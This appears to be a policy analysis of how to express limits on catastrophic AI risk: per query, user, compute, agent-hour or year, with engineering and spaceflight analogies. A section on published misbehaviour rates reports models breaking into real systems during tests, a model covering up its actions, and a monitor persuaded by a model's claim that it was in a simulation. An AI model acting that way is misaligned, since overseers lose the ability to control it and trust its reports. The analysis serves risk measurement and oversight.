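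Multiple accounts make the count of users less reliable. If each of the 1,000 attackers opened ten accounts, the average risk per malicious account would fall by 90 percent, although the same people would be making the same attempts. Extra accounts could also increase the real risk, because a company that bans an account after several suspicious requests may not recognise the owner's next account. Counting accounts can also understate the number of users, as when thousands of people use a model through one business's account. A regulator would have to decide whether to count that business as one user or thousands, and the developer may not know how many people use the account.

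Verifying identities would improve the count, but it would somewhat reduce users' privacy and could discourage people from seeking help with sensitive problems. A company could limit verification to its most dangerous features. xAI's 2025 frameworks allowed for answering restricted queries from some "vetted, highly trusted users", such as safety auditors and large business customers. Its 2026 framework provides for restricting a model's full functionality to a limited set of trusted parties.

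This arrangement suggests setting separate limits for different groups of users. Suppose a regulator gave half of the invented developer's annual allowance to 1,000 vetted organisations and half to a billion members of the public. The limit would be 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per organisation and 5 × 10<sup>-14</sup> per member of the public. A vetted organisation could then carry a million times as much risk as an ordinary user, but the developer couldn't offset a dangerous customer in the vetted group against the public's low average. The developer would also have to consider stolen accounts, since an attacker who took over a vetted organisation's account would get its access without being vetted.

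## Limits per unit of compute and per hour of AI work

Compute is harder to inflate than a count of queries or users. Splitting a task adds queries and opening new accounts adds users, but every operation a model performs has to run on a chip that someone pays for. Several laws already refer to compute, though for a different purpose.

### A threshold is not a limit per operation

The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations determines which models are subject to extra duties, but it doesn't limit how much risk they may pose. A risk limit per unit of compute would set a maximum probability of catastrophe for each unit, so a company that used more compute would be allowed to impose more risk.

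Suppose a developer trains one model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and another with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Both exceed the European threshold, so the same duties apply to each. Under a limit on risk per training operation, the larger model would be allowed ten times as much risk, although it is probably more capable and therefore more dangerous. Training compute is useful for choosing which models to examine, but dividing risk by it rewards developers for bigger training runs.

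*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European threshold with a revoked American order that set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and with an emerging British code. None of the three attaches any duty to inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer queries or work on tasks.

### Training compute and inference compute

Training compute gives a rough idea of what a model can do, and inference compute gives a rough idea of how much work it does. Inference compute is the better candidate for a unit of exposure because it grows with use, while a finished model's training compute is fixed.

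A larger share of compute now goes to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about four units of inference compute for every unit of training compute, and projects that inference's share will keep growing. One reason is the spread of reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. They can perform better on a question by using more compute on it.

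*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training compute. Pre-training is the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations matches one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> by using 10,000 times more inference compute. The smaller model is below the European threshold, and the larger one is 100 times over it. Performance often stops improving after inference compute grows by a few orders of magnitude, but developers are finding ways to delay that point.

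Agent teams also shift risk towards inference. Ansari argues that an agent's capability comes as much from its scaffolding as from the model. Scaffolding is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to keep working. A company can run one model as a thousand cooperating agents without further training.

Total inference compute can still fail to reflect the most dangerous uses. Ord expects that people may at first scale up inference for a few important tasks, perhaps by a factor of 100,000. If the invented developer did this for one query in a million, its total compute would rise by only 10 percent, and a limit per operation would permit only 10 percent more risk. But a million queries in year one might then perform at the level of a much more capable model, and someone seeking a weapon may need only a few of them. Total compute probably tracks agents' routine mistakes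 better than this kind of misuse.

Ord would keep thresholds on training compute, because the most capable models will probably still need a lot of it. One possible change is a lower threshold, such as 10<sup>24</sup> operations, for models that developers have trained further to use large amounts of inference. Ord warns that this would make the rules more complex and blur a clear boundary.

Developers also use inference during training, for example when one model generates the data that trains the next. Ord says this counts towards the European threshold. A risk limit that covered only customers' inference would leave out this use, even though a model doing this work inside the company could cause harm.

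### Who can measure compute

Developers are best placed to measure both kinds of compute, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that they may not disclose, or even track, exactly how much they use in training. Cloud companies could provide a check, and Ansari describes proposals for them to keep records and verify what their customers do.

These proposals mainly concern training, where a few identifiable customers run long jobs. Inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software, and monitoring individual queries intrudes much more on users' privacy. A limit per unit of compute would require only each customer's total compute use, which reveals far less than their queries do.

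Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference. Companies already sell or use the underlying technology for fifteen of them, but none is adequate against a state that runs the models itself and has strong technical capabilities. Cloud records don't cover what people run on their own computers.

### Why the same compute does more each year

An operation in 2026 achieves more than an operation in 2023 because algorithms and training data have improved. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how fast this happens. The research group Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed a factor of about 4 a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studies inference, estimated about 3.

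Other estimates vary more widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for ten times or more. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability. Its average depends on weights the author chose subjectively.

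A single rate may not fit all models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. The gains from both depend on how much compute a developer uses, so small models may have improved at a different pace from large ones.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less strict as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, a capability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> training operations today would take about 10<sup>24</sup> in two years, and a model with that capability would fall below the European threshold. If efficiency improves by a factor of 60 a year, it would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that a threshold meant to catch dangerous models has to fall over time. It adds that compute-based rules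 would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train such a model.

A fixed risk limit per operation moves in the opposite direction. The table applies the estimate of 3 times a year for inference to the hypothetical developer, whose compute grows fivefold. A unit of work is a fixed amount of the same kind of task.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used (index) | 1 | 5 |
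| Work done per unit of compute | 1 | 3 |
| Total work done | 1 | 15 |
| Total risk permitted, in ten-thousandths | 1 | 5 |
| Risk permitted per unit of work, in ten-thousandths | 1 | 0.33 |

The total permitted risk rises fivefold, but the risk per unit of work has to fall by two-thirds. If it stayed the same, the developer would impose a risk of 15 in 10,000, three times the limit. A regulator might try to correct for efficiency by counting "effective" compute, meaning operations multiplied by the efficiency gain, but that would permit the full 15 in 10,000.

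The developer could also use the efficiency gain to attempt harder tasks instead of more of the same ones. The limit per operation would stay the same but would now cover abilities that no model had when the regulator set it. A limit based on the damage from faulty code might then apply to agents that can design a pathogen. The regulator would have to review the hazard itself, because it cannot find out which new harms have become possible by adjusting the limit for efficiency.

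### Money as a denominator

Money is easier to audit than operations, and few companies would waste large sums to gain a bigger risk allowance. But spending on AI is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. A limit per dollar set in 2023 would now permit Anthropic about 90 times as much total risk.

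Prices also change for reasons unrelated to danger. *The Price of Progress* tries to separate these reasons by looking at models with downloadable weights, whose prices competition should keep close to cost, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware to estimate the improvement in algorithms. A limit per dollar would combine all of these effects. If a chip supplier halved its prices, a developer could do the same work for half the money but would lose half its allowance. Two companies with different discounts would get different allowances for the same work.

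Attackers have to pay for inference every time they use it, which may offer some protection for now. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord's work on the economics of inference, argues that this burden may not last because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. At the rate of improvement in the table, an attack that needs $10,000 of inference today would need about $1,100 in two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

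### The agent-hour

The agent-hour is the closest counterpart to the flight hour, because it measures the time a system is acting and could do damage. Ten agents that each work for an hour add up to ten agent-hours, whether or not they work at the same time.

An hour of agent work is a less stable unit than an hour of flight, which has stayed fairly comparable over the decades because large jets cruise at about the same speed. If a new model performs the same actions twice as fast, the agent-hours halve and the risk per agent-hour doubles, although the task is no more dangerous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives faster models as one reason why duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy. Another is that an agent can divide its work among subagents, which shortens the elapsed time but not necessarily the total agent-hours.

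The work itself is changing too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine results from 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They estimate that the most capable models improve by 0.55 units a year, and they relate the scale to the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate:

task length = e<sup>3.69 × capability − 4.58</sup>

An increase of 0.55 units multiplies the task length by about 7.6. These lengths are in human working time, so a five-hour task would take a person five hours, but an agent might finish it in minutes. A regulator would have to specify whether an hour meant human working time or the agent's running time.

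Most agent work still comes in short stretches. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped. Stretches at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

### What companies would have to log

To count agent-hours, a company would need to record when each agent starts, pauses and stops, which task it is working on, and which agent or person started it. To explain differences in risk, the company would also need the model version, the safeguards, the agent's permissions, and a list of its actions showing which a person approved. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles for managing risk from agents.

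After an incident, investigators may need more than that. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that incident reports rely largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning and browser history.

Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code because it runs the product, but it can't reliably group the separate requests that customers' own agents send to its models. Those customers would have to report their agent-hours or attach a session label to each request. A regulator that counted only sessions in the developer's own products would miss much of the activity.

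### When tasks get longer

Like the risk of take-off in a flight, a risk that occurs once per task looks smaller per hour when tasks get longer. For example, if an agent has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a serious incident when it first gains access to a company's systems, and no risk afterwards, a longer task has the same total risk but a lower average risk per hour.

| Length of task | Tasks in a million agent-hours | Expected incidents in a million agent-hours |
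|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 million | 1 |
| 1 hour | 1 million | 0.1 |
| 10 hours | 100,000 | 0.01 |

The rate per agent-hour falls a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but gaining access is just as dangerous. If the company still ran 10 million tasks a year and each took ten hours instead of six minutes, it would use 100 million agent-hours and expect one incident, as before, but a limit of one incident per million agent-hours would permit 100 incidents.

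Counting tasks would solve this problem for dangers that come with gaining access. For other dangers, it may be better to count actions that could do lasting damage. Anthropic used Claude to assess nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through other software. Claude classified 0.8 percent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Most irreversible actions are harmless, so a regulator would need a narrower category, such as deleting records or transferring large sums.

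### Published rates of misbehaviour

Companies have begun to publish counts of agents' misbehaviour, usually per transcript (the record of all or part of one agent's run). In the clearest example, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had given the models internet access they were not supposed to have.

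Anthropic found three incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incident as severe. The table shows how much the incident rate depends on what Anthropic counted.

| Event counted | Transcripts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
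| 3 incidents | 141,000 from cybersecurity tests | 1 in 47,000 |
| 6 runs involved in those incidents | 141,000 from cybersecurity tests | 1 in 23,500 |
| 4 incidents | 481 million of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 5,000 times the lowest. The six runs count as three incidents because four of them, all from one test, attacked the same target. The large scan included subagent logs and many transcripts from tasks unrelated to hacking, so most of it probably offered little opportunity for this kind of incident. Even the smaller set doesn't represent ordinary use, because the models were attempting cyberattacks without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products.

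Two other figures come from routine coding work. *Claude Code*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic safety document, reports clear cases of a model covering up its actions in fewer than one in a million transcripts. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and that none triggered the highest severity level. If there were 30 million runs, the earlier rule for tests without a failure puts the true rate below about one in 10 million, with 95 percent confidence.

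That calculation assumes that the monitor catches every serious case. Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on three of its incidents and found that they would have missed the one the company considered most worrying. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning persuaded the monitor.

None of these rates is per hour. Anthropic reports that each run in its four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, but calculating a rate per agent-hour also requires the total length of the runs without incidents. The three incidents in 141,000 transcripts would amount to one per 47,000 agent-hours if the transcripts averaged one hour each, or one per 470,000 if they averaged ten.

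## Limits per calendar year

With a limit per calendar year, nobody has to choose between queries, transcripts and agent-hours as the unit of exposure. A company still needs such counts to estimate its risk, but they don't affect how much risk it may impose, so adding harmless traffic doesn't make the limit easier to meet.

A limit per year also makes it easier to calculate a person's lifetime risk. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, someone who lives for 80 years has about a 0.8 percent chance of seeing one. Calculating this from a limit per query would require a forecast of usage over those 80 years.

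Yearly figures make AI easier to compare with other dangers, because nuclear regulators, insurers and police forces already count by the year. Anterola and colleagues, for example, cite an FBI count of $16.6 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2024. Yearly records can also be used to check predictions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals don't change, its makers know to review it. This works for common harms like fraud, but not for a catastrophe with an estimated yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, which would almost certainly not happen in any given year even if the estimate were ten times too low.

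### A yearly tolerance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* expresses risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, a developer can instead describe a scenario and limit its probability. The paper's example is a maximum 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That would be a loose limit in practice, since it allows a 65 percent chance of at least one such attack in ten years.

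Developers can't measure this probability directly, so the framework has them translate it into pairs of thresholds. Each pair consists of a capability level, such as a score on hacking tasks, and the safeguards required at that level. Suppose a new model would double the number of successful attacks if it had no safeguards. If safeguards were previously allowed to let through 2 percent of those attacks, they must now let through no more than 1 percent. If the developer can't achieve that, it has to pause development until it can.

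### Calculating expected annual damage

SaferAI, the organisation behind that framework, has also tried to estimate yearly risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they multiply four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

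The first two factors together give the frequency of attacks. Murray and colleagues estimate them separately because AI can attract new attackers and help existing ones work faster. An attacker may have to break in, spread through a network and encrypt files, so the chance of success is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the previous one succeeded.

The table shows the calculation with invented numbers for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

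| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 12% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Expected annual damage | $1 billion | $1.98 billion |

No factor rises by more than a quarter, but the total almost doubles. Similarly, in the SaferAI models, all four factors contribute to the increase and none dominates across the nine scenarios.

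To estimate the effect of AI, experts assume that attackers have an AI able to solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty, then give each factor a value and a range around it. A computer repeatedly draws a number from each range and multiplies the numbers together to produce a range for the total. With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios.

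Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts estimated one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and a language model playing five invented experts estimated the others. When the model also estimated the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The resulting totals could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts were sometimes inconsistent too. One estimated a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI.

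The benchmarks are another weakness. Neither tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, which is central to phishing. The best model in the study solved 55 percent of the tasks in one of them, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues considered that benchmark saturated, with a top score of about 93 percent.

According to Murray and colleagues, the ranges express the experts' uncertainty about each factor, not its natural variation. A 10 percent probability of more than $1 billion in annual damage therefore means there is a 10 percent chance that average annual damage exceeds $1 billion. It is easy to misread this as a prediction that damage will exceed $1 billion in one year out of ten.

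### Many small losses or one disaster

Like any measure of expected harm, an annual damage figure doesn't distinguish many small losses from one disaster. In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative calculation, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year in cyber damage, about 73 percent of it from phishing and other simple, high-volume attacks. The total far exceeds the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, but that threshold applies to a single incident, and most of these attacks would each fall far below it. A limit on catastrophic risk should therefore apply to single events of a given size, not to total damage.

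Anterola and colleagues also calculate how far a developer would have to restrict access to meet a yearly limit on damage. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what they would have with public release. To keep it below $500 million, the developer would have to reduce access to about 0.74 percent. These percentages depend on the same rough assumptions as the estimate of total yearly damage.

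### Russell's ceiling for extinction

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, has proposed a yearly limit on extinction risk. In testimony on 2 December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he put the risk that humanity would accept as reasonable at "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He compared this with the background risk from asteroids.

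Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, reports that Russell gives a range of 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, reasoning from an acceptable nuclear meltdown risk of 1 in 10 million per year. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives the meltdown figure as 1 in a million. Both meltdown figures are much stricter than the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage, and neither account specifies whether its figure covers one reactor or all of them. The asteroid comparison is the firmer basis for the ceiling.

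Russell's limit is 10,000 times stricter than the hypothetical developer's annual cap, but it applies to a much larger harm. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 100 million annual chance of extinction means 80 expected deaths a year, not counting future generations, compared with 0.1 for a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an event that kills 1,000 people.

The accounts also differ on how far AI exceeds the ceiling. Koch gives a factor of 10 million, which equals the 1 in 10 risk that some chief executives acknowledge divided by 1 in 100 million. Whitworth quotes Russell as saying 100,000 to a million. The executives' estimates are reported without a time period, which could explain the gap. A 10 percent risk spread over a century is about 1 in 1,000 per year, which is 100,000 times the looser end of Russell's range for the ceiling and a million times the stricter end.

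### Converting between periods

The formula that converts an annual limit into a limit per query also converts a risk over several years into a yearly one. If P is the chance of an event over T years, and the chance is the same each year, the yearly chance is:

r = 1 − (1 − P)<sup>1/T</sup>

A 10 percent chance over five years is therefore about 2.1 percent a year.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a five-year period. It reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts gave anonymous estimates, saw each other's reasons and revised. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and each of the 272 experts rated those within their expertise. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organisations and governments added no new measures against AI risks. A catastrophic outcome meant,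 for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 were at 5 percent or more.

The table converts some of these figures and two estimates of extinction risk. One estimate is the personal view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). The other is from a forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite.

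| Estimate | Chance over the whole period | Yearly chance, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities (Delphi experts) | 21.5% over five years | 4.7% |
| The same, with pragmatic measures | 12% over five years | 2.5% |
| Extinction from AI (Hubinger) | Over 10% in a decade | Over 1% |
| Extinction from AI (tournament forecasters) | About 3% this century | 0.04% |

Hubinger's estimate is at least a million times Russell's ceiling, and the forecasters' estimate is about 40,000 times that ceiling. The Delphi figures can't be compared with it because a loss of $100 billion is far from extinction.

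The experts' estimates for the 18 risks can't simply be added up to check an annual cap. If each risk were 10 percent and independent of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent, but if all 18 described the same event, it would be 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated, but did not ask for the combined probability. Some categories also overlap, so an AI-assisted biological weapon could count under two of them. The percentages summarise what the experts believe, and small changes in the definition of a catastrophe could move individual risks above or below 10 percent.

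### Why the yearly risk probably isn't constant

AI changes too quickly for us to assume that its yearly risk is constant, though that assumption is reasonable for asteroids. The table shows three ways to reach a 10 percent risk over five years.

| Year | Constant risk | Risk doubles each year | Risk halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
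| 4 | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 5.3% | 0.3% |

Under an annual cap of 1 percent, the constant risk exceeds the cap every year. The doubling risk stays within the cap for the first two years but is more than five times the cap by the fifth. A regulator who had only the five-year figure couldn't tell these cases apart.

One part of the risk can change within months. Anterola and colleagues describe tests in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never completed the attack in ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, released in April, completed it in six of ten. A simulation doesn't measure success against real companies. The Delphi experts had given their five-year estimates only a few months earlier.

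The risk could also fall if defences improve faster than attacks or if most of the danger from a hidden flaw passes soon after release. Experts who estimate risks for an annual cap should therefore estimate each year separately and revise their estimates when a much more capable model appears.

### When growth brings benefits

The most serious objection to an annual cap is that it makes growth harder even when growth is good. If usage grows tenfold, each query must be ten times safer, whether people use the service to write advertisements or to diagnose cancer.

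Whether this is a good trade depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. Suppose the hypothetical developer's medical uses prevent 500 deaths in year one and, after tenfold growth, would prevent 5,000 in year two. Suppose the growth would also raise the annual probability of catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the catastrophe would kill 1,000 people, that rise adds 0.9 expected deaths a year, so a cap that stopped the growth would forgo preventing 4,500 deaths to avoid less than one. If it would kill 100 million, the same rise adds 90,000 expected deaths a year, twenty times the 4,500 additional deaths the growth would prevent.

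A regulator can raise an annual cap after weighing the benefits, and would have to do so openly, whereas a rate-based limit allows extra queries even if they are worth very little.

Some benefits also reduce the risk. Anterola and colleagues' total of $67.9 billion leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders. If defenders cancelled 75 percent of the damage from the simple attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. A cap on net harm would give companies credit for this help, but they would have an incentive to exaggerate it.

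### Harm that takes years to arrive

An annual cap, like the twelve-month period that Koessler and colleagues suggest, can miss help towards a biological attack, because the weapon may take more than a year to develop. If the cap counts harm in the year it occurs, help that a model gives in 2027 towards an attack in 2030 adds nothing to the risk for 2027, and the developer may have retired the model by 2030.

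A regulator could close the gap by assigning the risk to the year in which the model gives the help, however long the harm takes. If a developer published a model's weights, the risk from all later misuse would then count against the limit for the year of publication. The disadvantage is that someone has to estimate what people will do with the model many years later.

The boundary between calendar years creates a smaller problem. A company could make one risky release in December and another in January, using two years' allowance within two months. Applying the cap to any period of twelve consecutive months would prevent this.

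### Faster agents

A year in which millions of fast agents work around the clock may contain more activity than the previous ten years combined. In the ransomware example, if agents let each of the 200 groups make 5,000 attempts a year instead of 50 and nothing else changed, expected damage would rise from $1 billion to $100 billion. Anterola and colleagues warn that their model may underestimate this effect because it ties the number of extra attacks to past levels. If AI runs attacks on its own, the number of attacks may depend more on what AI can do than on how many criminals there are.

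More AI activity is a weak reason to raise the permitted risk per year, because that activity is what endangers people, and a year is still the same length of time for them. Rapid growth is a better reason to estimate the risk more often. If agents' work can multiply within months, an estimate from January may be useless by summer, so a yearly cap might need monthly or quarterly checks.

### Who holds the cap

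Whoever sets an annual cap must also decide whether it applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. Suppose ten companies have six models each and the cap is 1 in 10,000. If the cap applies to each model, the total risk can reach about 60 in 10,000 a year. If it applies to each company, the total can reach 10 in 10,000, and only a cap on the whole industry keeps it at 1 in 10,000. Russell's ceiling makes sense only as a limit for the whole world, since humanity can go extinct only once. If ten companies shared the looser version equally, each would get 1 in a billion.

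Equal shares of the industry's cap would give a start-up with a thousand users the same allowance as a company with a billion. Dividing the cap in proportion to usage would seem fairer to the large company and would still keep the industry's total fixed, but it would again reward companies for inflating their query counts.

The Delphi experts rated general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, such as regulators, as the most responsible for addressing nearly all the risks. They rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable but much less responsible. This fits an arrangement in which a public body sets the total and companies hold the allowances. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* would have regulators set the total through a democratic process, and companies would set and publish their own tolerance until then. Russell has also asked governments to set acceptable levels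 "for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*. If they did, the separate levels would still have to add up to a total that people accept.

No existing body could enforce a cap shared across companies. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for failing to meet a standard common to all developers.

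## Limits that combine several units

An annual cap limits a developer's total risk, but it doesn't determine whether the developer should release a particular model or how safe the average query has to be. Those decisions require limits in smaller units. Engineers in other fields have faced the same problem, and some of their standards use more than one unit.

### Switching units when demands become frequent

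IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety functions, the automatic systems that keep machines and industrial plants safe, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each time the function has to act is called a demand. If demands come no more than once a year, the standard limits the average probability of a dangerous failure per demand. If they come more often, or if the function works continuously, the standard limits the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Intertek (2026), a testing company, says this difference makes intuitive sense.

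Level 2 of the standard's four safety levels requires fewer than 1 failure in 100 demands or fewer than 1 in a million hours, depending on the unit. With one demand a year, 1 failure in 100 demands means one failure a century. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 failure in a million hours means one in about 114 years. The two limits are therefore nearly equal at one demand a year, which is where the standard switches between them. According to the chip maker Analog Devices, they match at one demand per 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months. With 20 demands a year, the limit per demand would allow a failure every five years, while the limit per hour would still allow one in 114 years.

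Engineers can also start from a tolerable total accident rate and work backwards to a limit for one component. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) does this for a valve that releases gas to be burned off at an industrial plant. It allows one accident in 10,000 years. Its figures imply a mechanical backup that fails 1 time in 100, so the valve can be allowed to fail once in 100 years. The table also gives the equivalent limit per hour.

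| Demands per year | Failures permitted per demand | Failures permitted per hour | Tests needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 200 | 1.1 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 500 | 1.1 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 9 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 18 |
| 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.1 × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 36 |

The limit per demand tightens as demands increase, just as a limit per query does under an annual cap. The tests in the last column would find hidden failures before the next demand, but Lundteigen and colleagues consider such frequent testing unrealistic, partly because it would wear out the equipment.

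The choice of unit also changes the safety level the valve needs. Its limit per demand corresponds to level 2 for up to ten demands a year and level 3 for 20, but its limit per hour corresponds only to level 1. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process industries such as oil and chemicals, permits either unit when demands come more than once a year but, as Lundteigen and colleagues point out, gives no guidance on how to choose.

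An AI regulator couldn't copy these limits unchanged. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that the standard doesn't allow anyone to claim better than 1 failure in 100,000 demands or 1 in a billion hours. The invented developer's year-one limit of 10<sup>-16</sup> per query is 100 billion times lower than the first limit, so the developer couldn't claim that any single filter meets it. The standard's average probability of failure on demand also measures how often a function is unavailable. A running filter counts as available even when it misjudges a dangerous query, so an AI version would have to count wrong decisions too.

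### One limit per launch and another per year

American rules for commercial rockets set a separate limit for each flight. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*, a launch may cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties among the public, where a casualty is a death or serious injury. The risk to any one member of the public may be no more than 1 in a million. Each re-entry has its own allowance, with the same limits, because the FAA separated launch from re-entry in the same rule that combined the limits for debris, toxic release and blast. A capsule that launches and re-enters therefore gets two allowances, and a company that launches 100 times a year gets 100 launch allowances.

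The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), also known as RCC 321, is an advisory standard for American military test ranges. It limits expected casualties among the public to 0.0001 per mission and 0.003 per year. Thirty missions at the full per-mission limit would reach the yearly limit, so a range that flew 100 missions in a year would have to keep the average to 0.00003 per mission.

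The limit per mission is more binding than the annual limit, because under the standard a mission "must not" exceed its limit, while a year's missions only "should not" exceed theirs. Ranges normally estimate the risk of each mission and periodically check that their policy is consistent with the annual limit. They may rely on an annual measure alone only if they fly often and each mission's risk is roughly a hundredth of the limit per mission. At that level, it would take about 3,000 missions to reach the annual limit.

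Like IEC 61508, the ranges' standard relies more on time-based limits when an activity is frequent. AI queries are frequent and individually low in risk, so an annual measure suits them. New model releases are few, and each may carry much more risk, so they are better candidates for separate limits.

### When thousands of satellites fall

Satellite regulators first limited the risk from each object and later had to consider the total risk. In 2001 the US government adopted a guideline that a spacecraft falling back to Earth should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a casualty. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2024) applies the same figure to each re-entry. Pardini and Anselmo (2026) count 2,355 sizeable objects that fell without control from 2010 to 2024, or about three a week.

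Large constellations could increase the total risk even if every satellite met the limit. An operator with 10,000 satellites that each last five years would dispose of 2,000 a year. If each one were exactly at the limit, they would cause 0.2 expected casualties a year, or one every five years.

The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023) estimated a total of 0.072 expected casualties on the ground from all falling space objects in 2021. It projected about 0.6 a year by 2035 if companies completed twelve proposed constellations and debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites survived re-entry. Starlink launches accounted for more than 85 percent of the projected risk. SpaceX says its satellites burn up completely and called the analysis "deeply flawed", as Landymore reported in Futurism. The FAA agreed that the increase in risk is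 minimal if no debris survives.

The total also depends on what regulators include. A stack of 60 early Starlink satellites weighed about 17 tons, but the rocket stage that carried them into orbit weighed more than 25 tons. A limit that covered only the satellites would not count the rocket stage.

Regulators have mostly changed their guidance and been slower to adopt a binding limit on total risk. The 2019 update to the American guidelines kept the 1 in 10,000 figure and advised operators of large constellations to limit their cumulative risk, but the passage the FAA quotes gives no number for that limit. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, recommends evaluating casualty risk for a whole system each year as well as for each satellite.

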